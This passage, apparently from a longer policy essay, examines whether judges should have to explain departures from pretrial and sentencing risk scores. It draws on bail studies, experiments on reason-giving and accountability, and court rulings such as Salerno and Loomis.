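The mid-Atlantic study combines harsher and more lenient departures. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers only judges' responses to recommendations to release. It compares bail judges who represent different areas and were not bound by the tool's advice. About 15% of the judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

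The judges who followed the tool most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. This comparison avoids most of the missing-outcome problem because it counts every defendant a judge handled, jailed or not. If jailing people against the recommendation prevented much crime, the stricter judges' defendants should have committed less of it. Racial gaps in detention were also narrower among the judges who followed the tool more often.

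The judges who departed tended to give more weight to criminal records and serious charges than the tool did. Philadelphia's judges gave much the same reasons for departures in 1981, citing facts already in the grid. Counting a record twice adds no information, but a judge who thinks the tool gives it too little weight may be right.

Comparisons between judges are fair only if the judges get similar defendants, which is harder to ensure when they serve different areas. A strict judge in a high-crime district might be keeping the reoffending rate from rising higher. An unchanged rate may also reflect two effects that cancel out, if jail prevents offences while people are held but leads to more later because they lost their jobs. For a court deciding whether to discourage harsher departures, though, the net effect is what matters, and in this study those departures did not measurably improve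 safety.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in which the officials who hold first bail hearings saw the PSA and its recommendation in half of cases. Court staff numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In every case, the official had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area.

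*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. It counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who was then arrested again.

Researchers can't observe the first kind, needless bail, for the usual reason, but the random split lets them measure how much the PSA changed it without knowing the total. Suppose 75 of every 100 people in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released without paying. If officials who see the PSA release 58 of those 75 without payment and officials who don't see it release 56, the first group has demanded money needlessly from 17 people and the second from 19. The difference is two people, and it would still be two if 70 or 80 people, rather than 75, would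 have stayed out of trouble.

Seeing the PSA made no detectable difference to either kind of error. It also did not make officials detectably better at choosing when to depart. For example, when the PSA recommended money bail, officials who saw the recommendation were no better than those who didn't at identifying people who could safely be released without paying.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. No court ran that way, so they could only calculate a range, but even the favourable end of it had more needless money bail than the officials' own decisions. The evidence clearly favours the officials if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower weights the data can't settle the matter, and at no weight did they favour the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues' longer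 2024 version reports that, for violent arrests, the recommendation alone made significantly more errors overall. (Only 5% of defendants had such an arrest, so by that measure nearly any stricter rule will look worse.)

These findings conflict less than they seem to with the mid-Atlantic study, where the score beat most judges. In the half of cases decided without the PSA, its recommendation would have been money bail 36.5% of the time, while officials set it 25.2% of the time. A rule that requires money bail from more people will almost always require it needlessly from more people, however well the underlying score ranks them. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect from the mid-Atlantic comparison by holding the release rate fixed. Dane County's result concerns the recommendation, which depends on the county's choice of cut-off as well as the score. It therefore shows that the local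 policy was harsher than the officials, but not that the officials were better at prediction.

Ben-Michael and colleagues would advise following the PSA only when a defendant has high scores for both missing court and a new arrest, plus the warning flag for violence. Even then, the gain from following it was tiny. A rule that makes every departure harder would apply mostly to cases where this study found no reason to prefer the PSA's recommendation.

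The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases. Its summary reports that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% avoided money bail when the official saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the official didn't. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial gaps did not change either.

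Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed court was much the same at every score. The other is that bail changed few defendants' behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but behave if they had to put up money. If that is right, even an official with perfect foresight could have prevented little misconduct by setting bail well, and following the score or departing from it would have made little difference to crime, though it would still have affected the people who had to raise the money.

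### The same score in Utah

A related trial in four Utah counties used the PSA with much harsher judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in which a judge made the first bail decision from the file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table compares those decisions with the recommendation, using percentages from Ben-Michael and colleagues and Imai and colleagues.

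| Share of all cases | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Harsher than recommended | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| More lenient than recommended | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Showing the PSA raised agreement by about six points in both places. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and similarly finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

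The raw arrest figures from Utah suggest that its judges may have known something about risk that the recommendation didn't reflect. In the group without the PSA, people whom judges released without money were later arrested less often than the rest, whether or not the recommendation favoured such release. When it did, police later arrested 9.8% of those released without money and 14.0% of the others. When it didn't, the figures were 17.4% and 23.1%.

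This is weaker evidence for judges than it looks. The recommendation here is only a yes or no, so judges may have noticed differences in criminal record that the full PSA scores would also have shown. Imai and colleagues also warn that the raw figures can't show how the people who got money bail would have behaved without it. Even at face value, 14.0% is not a high risk, since about 86 of every 100 people whom the judges treated more harshly than recommended were not arrested for a new offence within two years.

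### Departures by staff

In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could also recommend overruling the tool in certain situations, if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Judges, who didn't need approval, departed about equally in both directions. In every 100 cases, roughly 10 people stayed in jail and 9 were released against the recommendation.

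An approval rule may block lenient departures, since a supervisor who approves a release shares the blame if it goes wrong. Officers may also have been allowed to request departures mostly in dangerous situations. The aggravating factors they noted did predict misconduct, so their warnings had some value. Departures that mostly go in one direction can still be accurate, but a system that almost never approves lenient ones will miss the defendants whose scores are too high.

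A duty to justify departures can also lead officials to make them in ways that go unrecorded. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around bail systems, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers must give the court a written justification for overruling the tool. Many acknowledged that they also influenced the result informally, through the answers they entered. One question on Virginia's bail instrument is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer counted any job that filled the person's time, whether or not it was documented or taxed. If Cole did odd jobs for cash, his risk level could depend on who interviewed him.

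An adjustment like this never appears in the statistics as a departure. If the officer was right about Cole, a researcher will credit the tool with a good prediction. Studies that compare "the score" with "the judge" therefore partly compare an officer's judgement with a judge's.

The strongest case for human departures comes from child welfare, where staff use risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Riley cites research suggesting that caseworkers' departures may improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

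Noticing a mistake in a score takes a different skill from predicting better than a correct score. A person can see that a form is missing a conviction, or lists one twice, without being good at forecasting behaviour. The New Jersey judge who released Jonathan Mercedes found a pending charge that had been wrongly counted. Scoring errors are common enough to matter (the federal parole researchers disagreed with one in seven ranges), and a rule that made every departure equally burdensome would discourage judges from correcting them as well as from acting on hunches.

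### What counts as a mistake

All these studies judge decisions by later arrests and missed hearings, and an arrest is a poor measure of crime. Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A score trained on arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and will look accurate because police keep making arrests in the same way. A judge who treats the groups alike will look like a bad predictor. In *Amicus brief on risk assessment instruments in Pennsylvania*, Koepke argues on behalf of the advocacy group Upturn that scores learn racial disparities in this way and then reinforce them.

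The mid-Atlantic study partly answers this. Its results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on where police patrol, and when they looked at each racial group separately. In every subgroup tested, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score. The researchers also checked whether the judges who predicted badly were giving up accuracy for fairness, and found little sign of it. About a third of all judges had smaller racial gaps among people of equal risk than the score would have produced, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

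Another objection is that a judge may lawfully care about something other than risk. This has little force in the mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges may lawfully consider a fact only if it bears on misconduct. Judges there might still worry more about violence than about missed hearings, but 91% of them did worse than the score even when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. The objection is much stronger at sentencing, as Virginia's leniency towards young offenders shows, so a court can't use the 90% figure to argue that sentencing judges depart too much.

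Imai and colleagues raise a deeper problem: a risk score predicts what people will do if the judge does nothing, not how bail would change that. They distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who will behave either way, those who will behave only with bail, those who will behave only without it, and those who will get arrested either way. A score can't separate defendants who will behave only with bail from those who will get arrested either way, since both are high risks without bail. It also can't separate those who will behave either way from those who will behave only without bail, since both are low risks without it. A judge who sees that money bail would make Cole lose his flat and become harder to reach may be right to reject it, even if the score is right about his risk. Imai and colleagues propose a new kind of score that accounts for the effect of bail, though they haven't built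 one for any court.

Finally, the value of a departure depends on how accurate the score is. The city in Angelova and colleagues' study had built its tool from local records and updated it several times, and a modern machine-learning model given the same facts would have cut misconduct by only another 0.4 points. The PSA distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people well in New Mexico and badly in Dane County. Esthappan describes such tools as "laden with measurement errors". Ignoring a score that barely distinguishes people by risk does little harm, so a finding that judges should defer to the score in one county can't be assumed to hold in another.

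### One cost for strong and weak judges

A departure rule usually applies to every judge in a court. The mid-Atlantic figures give a rough estimate of the effect. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the stronger judges than under the score, and 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges. The average was 2.4 points higher, which implies that the weaker judges handled about 780 of every 1,000 releases. If every judge had ranked people as the score did, there would have been about 27 fewer cases of misconduct among the weaker judges' defendants and about 3 more among the stronger judges', a net fall of 24 per 1,000 releases.

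A duty to explain would not stop every departure. If it stopped half of each group's departures, and these were typical ones, misconduct would fall by a net 12 or so cases per 1,000 releases. The fall could be much smaller if, as in the earlier example of the judge who liked a shopkeeper, weaker judges are surer of themselves and find their reasons easier to write. But misconduct would rise only if the duty stopped the stronger judges' departures at more than eight times the rate of the weaker judges'. Requiring the same explanation from every judge is crude, but in a city like this one it would probably still reduce misconduct.

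The loss would fall on defendants who come before the best judges, such as a man with a high score whom a good judge would have sent to drug treatment instead of jail. Exempting those judges would be better in principle. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, so skill persists. But Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are too imprecise to grade most judges reliably, even with more than three years of data.

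Elsewhere, the same burden would instead mainly discourage whichever kind of departure is most common. If it prevented half of the departures in each direction, about 5 more people in every 100 would have to pay for their release in Dane County, where most departures are lenient, with no sign from the trial that crime would fall. In Utah, where nearly all departures are harsher, about 20 fewer people in every 100 would have to pay.

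## Whether writing reasons improves a decision

The estimates for Dane County and Utah assume that the duty to explain deters some departures but doesn't change the judge's thinking. Supporters of the duty hope that it changes the thinking too. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) quotes the former federal judge Richard Posner, who wrote that reasoning that "seemed sound 'in the head' may seem half-baked when written down". Judges say "it won't write" about an opinion whose reasoning fails during drafting.

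Neither Philadelphia's experiment nor Kentucky's law separated the effect of writing reasons from the effect of the recommendation that came with it. Researchers have run more direct tests of the duty to explain with students, pilots, doctors, government purchasing officers and Chinese judges deciding invented cases.

### Who is going to read the reason

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgement to somebody "accountability". Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability can reduce biases, make no difference or make them worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants an accurate answer, cares more about the reasoning than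 the result, knows the subject reasonably well and has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it.

A bail judge under a departure rule is in a poor position on most of these counts. The judge can see from the recommendation what the policymakers want, and doesn't have to explain agreeing with them. A judge who agrees hasn't necessarily thought any harder about Cole.

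The duty to give reasons also comes at an awkward time. Judges know at the start of the shift that departures need reasons, but the duty applies in a given case only once the judge has decided to depart. In a four-minute hearing, the judge is likely to use the reason to defend that decision. The Philadelphia judge who decided each case before looking up the range is an extreme example.

Appeal courts know the law well and examine how a judge reached a decision, but they review few bail orders. The press and voters mostly hear about a release after it has gone wrong. Kentucky's judges gave their reasons to a pretrial officer who knew the file but had no power to reject them. Some judges also don't accept that having to answer a risk score is legitimate. One in Virginia compared the score to a psychic.

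Professionals can respond to accountability by pleasing their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with real staff from several agencies. Participants who expected to answer to someone didn't always emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes preferred what that person would find acceptable. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise a similar concern that managers who use an algorithm and then report to an outsider can make worse decisions by guessing what the outsider would prefer. A judge who expects the appeal court to trust the PSA likewise has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right about Cole.

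After American intelligence agencies failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, some people called for analysts to be more accountable. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) answered that accountability was "no panacea" and that any such scheme needed careful field trials first, advice that would also suit courts.

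### Checking an automated aid

Some of these experiments involve automation bias. In one, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced what needed doing. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges didn't.

The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, so a measure that only made people ignore the aid would have made them worse off.

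Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability with a similar task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a comparable result from 52 students who had to pick out enemies in a simulated battle. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

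Professional pilots were harder to influence than students. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, making pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Bail judges are presumably more like the pilots than the students, since they already have a sense of professional duty and a routine.

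The students were accountable for their accuracy whether or not they followed the aid, whereas a departure rule requires judges to explain only their departures. This difference matters more than the sample sizes. In the flight task, a departure rule would have made students explain ignoring a wrong instruction but not following one, which would probably have increased the errors that accountability reduced in these experiments.

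The other difference is that the students had reliable gauges to check. Accountability might well encourage a judge to check whether the form lists Cole's convictions correctly, but the judge has no reliable way to check whether Cole will come back.

### Judges who wrote their reasons first

In the most relevant experiment, Liu recruited 145 judges at a training college in Zhejiang, China, in September 2016. In the case they read, three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them, hits the motorcycle, and one of the men dies. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and what sentence to give.

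Some judges also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, which another court would deal with. This information had no bearing on self-defence, so any effect on the sentence was a bias. Some judges decided immediately, some first wrote down reasons, and some had to wait one minute before continuing.

| | Sentence, bribe mentioned | Sentence, bribe not mentioned | Time before deciding | Confidence in the decision |
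|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided immediately | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 206 seconds | 72% |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 322 seconds | 64% |
| Waited a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 284 seconds | 66% |

Mentioning the bribe added about 1.3 years to the sentence when judges decided immediately, but only about four months when they wrote their reasons first. This result is encouraging but uncertain. Each average sentence is based on only 20 to 27 judges, and the true reduction in bias could be anywhere from nothing to about two years.

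Waiting a minute helped about as much as writing reasons, so the benefit may come from the pause. If so, a court could get it without requiring written reasons. The verdicts weakly favour writing, since the bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided immediately and by 14 among those who waited, but lowered it by 3 among those who wrote. However, any of these differences could be due to chance.

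The judges who wrote reasons took nearly two minutes longer than those who decided immediately. Even those who decided immediately averaged almost three and a half minutes on a single short case, which is longer than many bail hearings last.

The judges who wrote first had to set out what could justify each possible verdict, whereas a departure rule requires only reasons in favour of the departure. Liu cites an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues in which car experts were less swayed by an irrelevant starting price when they talked through reasons against it, so considering the other side may be an important part of the exercise.

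In Liu's second case, a waiter whose employer owes him three months' pay steals from his co-workers. In one version, he has recently left prison for an earlier theft. That theft should count against him, and it added about a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote first, so writing didn't make them disregard a relevant fact. The judges who wrote explained only why the sentence they had in mind was appropriate, and their confidence rose by about 6 points. In the first case, writing about both verdicts had lowered confidence by 7 points, though the two cases are only roughly comparable.

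Liu thinks confidence fell in the first case because writing brought out a conflict between feeling and law, which the second case didn't contain. That may be right, but the writing tasks differed as well. If arguing for one side is what made judges surer of themselves, a duty to explain could leave them more confident in their departures without making the departures any better. (The rise was only marginally significant, so this is a possibility worth testing and no more.)

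In a separate set of experiments, Liu asked 184 judges whether to reduce the compensation owed by a poor man who had injured a pedestrian while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle. Some judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict and others wrote them afterwards. Those who wrote their reasons first kept closer to the law. Telling judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions had no effect. The students couldn't reverse a decision or damage a judge's reputation, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from review by a real appeal court.

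*Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) found that judges who write justifications lean towards formal legal rules and away from their own sense of what would be fair, according to the summary in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*. For a judge using a risk score, the formal answer is usually to follow its recommendation. Virginia's judges spared many young offenders the prison terms their scores pointed to, and might have spared fewer if they had been required to explain each departure. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whether one thinks it right to imprison 20-year-olds because people their age tend to reoffend.

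### Reasons that leave out the real one

A judge can give legally sound written reasons that are not the real reasons for the decision. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied a precedent, which should have mattered a little, and the defendant's character, which should not have mattered at all. The precedent had no detectable effect. As Liu describes the results, the judges were more likely to convict the defendant when he seemed unsympathetic, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned his character.

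They wrote those reasons after reaching a verdict, as judges normally do when they explain a departure. An appeal court would have found nothing in the reasons to object to.

Chinese judges did something similar with a harmless influence, precedent. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that it significantly influenced their decisions, although most Chinese judges say it hardly affects them and they are not allowed to cite it as the basis for a judgment. The judges usually read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent longer on them, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. This suggests that people leave out whatever the rules tell them not to rely on, whether or not relying on it was wrong.

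*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which judges had a range of legal techniques available for justifying a biased result. Such results are easier to justify in bail law than in most fields because its tests are so broad. A judge who distrusts Cole because of his accent can write about his missed court date, which is real, relevant and already counted in the risk score. Judges in Kentucky needed even less skill to give "flight risk" as a reason.

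More demanding rules may also encourage judges to disclose less. Some Chinese judges write as little as possible, according to China Justice Observer, because a longer judgment gives the parties and the appeal court more places to find a mistake. The New Jersey judge who released Jonathan Mercedes might now also see a reason to write less.

Giving a reason can change nothing even when there is no hidden motive. In *Does reason-giving affect political attitudes?*, some people in Britain gave reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues. This made very little difference to how consistent, stable or polarised their opinions were. A judge who has set bail for twenty years may have equally settled views about which defendants will flee.

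### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The strongest field test of a duty to explain comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an "accountable justification" design, in which a doctor who does this sees a prompt asking for a reason. The reason appears in the patient's record, where colleagues can read it. If the doctor leaves the prompt blank, the record shows that no justification was given. Cancelling the prescription removes the prompt.

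Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the main trial in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to different combinations of three measures. Where clinicians had to give justifications, inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23% to 5% over 18 months, as Balbi reports in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*.

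Most of that fall, about 11 percentage points, would have happened without the justification requirement. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, puts the requirement's effect at 7 points, after allowing for the change at practices that did not have it. All the clinicians had received training and knew that researchers were watching.

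*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot, shows how strong such background changes can be. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the pilot found no significant effect from any of the measures tested. The overall prescribing rate for respiratory infections also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%. It would have stayed about the same if doctors had only been avoiding prompts by recording a different diagnosis.

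Seven points is still a substantial gain over a comparison group that was improving quickly, and other research is consistent with this result. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children's medicine, found that accountability and feedback on performance reduced bad prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone software.

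But the doctors may not have thought any harder. They knew colleagues would disapprove of an antibiotic for a cold, so the easy course was to conform, and here conforming was correct. The trial also tested telling doctors how their prescribing compared with their peers', without asking for reasons, and this cut inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 points. Concern for reputation could explain both results.

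This pressure is fine in medicine, where the guideline is right about nearly all of these prescriptions. A court can't assume its recommendations are right about nearly all defendants, so the same pressure would prevent some good departures as well as bad ones.

Drug-alert systems resemble a busy bail court more than the antibiotic prompt does. Many of them warn about a possible interaction or a doubtful dose and let the doctor override the warning by choosing a reason from a menu or typing a few words. A doctor who gets dozens of these warnings in a shift can write "will monitor" every time. The antibiotic prompt appeared for a narrow group of prescriptions that were hard to defend, and colleagues would see the doctor's answer.

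Even carefully designed prompts can fail. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers built six tools into the records system to encourage doctors to reduce diabetes drugs for older patients. Doctors could override the suggestions, and many typed comments about why they disagreed. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports an improvement of about 5 points in a pilot at two clinics, then no effect in the full trial. In the antibiotic research, the pilot found no effect but the larger trial did. A court that tries a new form for a few months would therefore get only weak evidence of whether it works.

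### Officials who had to justify a contract

A change in American purchasing rules is closer to a departure rule, because it kept a default and required officials to give a public reason for departing from it. The federal government normally has to let companies compete for its contracts. One programme, for small firms with disadvantaged owners, let officials choose a company without competition and without giving a reason. From March 2011, they had to publish a justification if the contract was worth more than $20 million.

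*Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025) shows that officials began to hold competitions much more often for the large contracts than for the small ones. The 2021 draft estimated that uncompetitive awards fell by 35 to 50 percentage points. The higher figure came from comparing contracts just above and just below $20 million, but the published version reports that sophisticated players were arranging for their contracts to fall on the convenient side of that line, which makes the comparison unreliable.

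Parole panels and pretrial officers could get around their rules in similar ways, by adjusting a severity rating or an answer on a form. People have more reason to keep cases from triggering a duty to explain when that duty matters more to them.

Even so, 35 points is a large effect for a paragraph of explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that officials can always find a reason for what they wanted to do. It probably helped that the reasons were public and that officials could easily hold a competition instead.

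Some effects were less welcome. Officials made fewer large awards under the programme. Firms with tribal connections won less often and firms around Washington, DC, won more. Stiglitz suggests that the duty favoured companies with access to professionals skilled at writing justifications. Something similar could happen at a bail hearing. If a judge has to write a paragraph to release Cole against a recommendation, Cole would benefit from a lawyer who has already prepared one. Defendants had no lawyer with them on Kentucky bail calls.

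### Reasons that somebody else writes

If writing improves a decision because the writer discovers its weak points, it matters who does the writing. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of the Zhejiang research, added an experiment in which judges delegated writing the reasons, as many judges do to law clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. One plausible explanation is that a judge who only has to announce a result never tries to defend it, and so never discovers when it can't be justified in writing.

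Generative AI, software that writes text on request, could make this kind of delegation available to every judge, including a magistrate with no clerk and thirty cases to hear in a morning. It can turn "flight risk" into a fluent paragraph about Cole's missed court date and his open case. Liu's experiment didn't involve AI. A judge who edits a draft closely may catch some of what they would have caught by writing it, but a judge who signs it unread has done less thinking than one who wrote the reasons.

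In the earlier model, the burden on the judge was 0.25 for a proper reason and 0.02 for a stock phrase. If software reduces the burden of a proper-looking reason to 0.02, the risk threshold for demanding money falls from 31.25% to 25.5%. A judge who puts Cole's risk at 28% then goes back to demanding money despite a recommendation to release him. The file now contains a page of individual reasoning instead of two words, and an appeal court would find it harder to tell that the judge had given the matter no more thought.

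When the recommendation is to detain, making reasons easier to write can help the defendant. The judge who kept Cole in jail because a dozen small signs in his favour were too much work to explain would release him if given a drafted explanation to sign. The colleague who likes well-spoken shopkeepers would also release him, but never found the explaining difficult.

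## What due process requires when a judge uses a score

A defendant might have a right to a written reason even if writing it didn't improve the judge's thinking, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing its basis. The Constitution's due process guarantee doesn't mention reasons or risk scores, so courts have had to decide what fair procedure means when a judge uses a score.

### The minimum at a detention hearing

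American courts usually start from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a man who lost his disability benefits. When someone says the government should have added a safeguard, such as a hearing or a written reason, a court weighs three things:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much the extra safeguard would help;
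3. what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

Suppose Cole wants a written reason from a judge who sets bail he can't pay. He could lose days or weeks of freedom, and perhaps his job. Writing the reason would take the judge a few minutes. The difficulty is that nobody knows how many wrong decisions written reasons prevent. Liu's experiment with Chinese judges suggested that writing reasons before deciding reduces one kind of bias, but the estimate was very uncertain. Courts therefore have to guess how much a written reason would help, and they have reached different conclusions.

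In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a 1984 federal law that lets judges jail dangerous defendants before trial. The Court said detention before trial must remain "the carefully limited exception", and it listed the law's protections. The defendant has a lawyer, can testify and can question witnesses. Prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would keep the public safe. A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately.

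The Court held that these protections were enough, but it didn't say that each was necessary. A state that leaves out written reasons can argue that its other protections make up for the omission. Civil rights lawyers read the case more strictly. The ACLU argued in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023) that *Salerno* and a later decision bar detention unless a judge finds that no alternative would serve the government's purpose.

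Federal trial judges also have a broader duty under Rule 9 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure to state their reasons for an order releasing or detaining a defendant, either in writing or aloud on the record, whatever a pretrial officer recommended. The rule doesn't guarantee much detail, though. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, cites research by Stephanie Holmes Didwania, who notes that federal judges usually rule on detention without issuing a written decision and that defendants rarely appeal these rulings.

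### The sentence of Eric Loomis

A convicted person is no longer presumed innocent, but in Wisconsin still has a right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on how that right applies to risk scores.

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the charges about the shooting, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

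The pre-sentence report, which a judge receives after a conviction, included three COMPAS scores for Loomis, all high, and a warning that such scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nonetheless presented the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

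Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores.

On appeal, Loomis objected that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, kept its formula secret. He argued that this was much like *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had relied partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis and the judge had seen the same report. It listed 21 questions with his answers, such as twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could check every one.

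Checking the answers is useful, but it helped Loomis less than it would help Cole under Kentucky's old checklist, which showed how many points each answer added. Suppose Cole has just lost his job and has 14 points, and his lawyer discovers that the missed court date belongs to another man. Correcting the mistake removes two points, so Cole drops to moderate risk and the law now recommends releasing him. If Loomis had found a mistake among his twelve arrests, he couldn't have worked out whether it mattered. He also couldn't argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, because he didn't know what weight it gave them.

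*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the court for never addressing this problem. That is slightly unfair, since the court acknowledged that Loomis couldn't review the calculation and held that he didn't need to. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) makes the more accurate criticism that the court listed several ways COMPAS might go wrong but didn't give defendants the access they needed to find out whether it had in their own cases.

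The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused without giving a reason.

Loomis also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The court accepted that this would be a concern if the score had decided the sentence, but it thought a score could help as one factor among several. The state's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. (A third objection, that COMPAS takes gender into account, failed because the court thought ignoring gender would make the scores less accurate. The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender, since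 the formula was secret.)

### A duty to explain reliance on the score

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor can it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison. These limits are hard to reconcile with one of the uses the court approved, diverting low-risk offenders from prison. If a judge spares one offender because of a low score and imprisons another who lacks one, the score has helped to determine who goes to prison.

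Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now state the limits and also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
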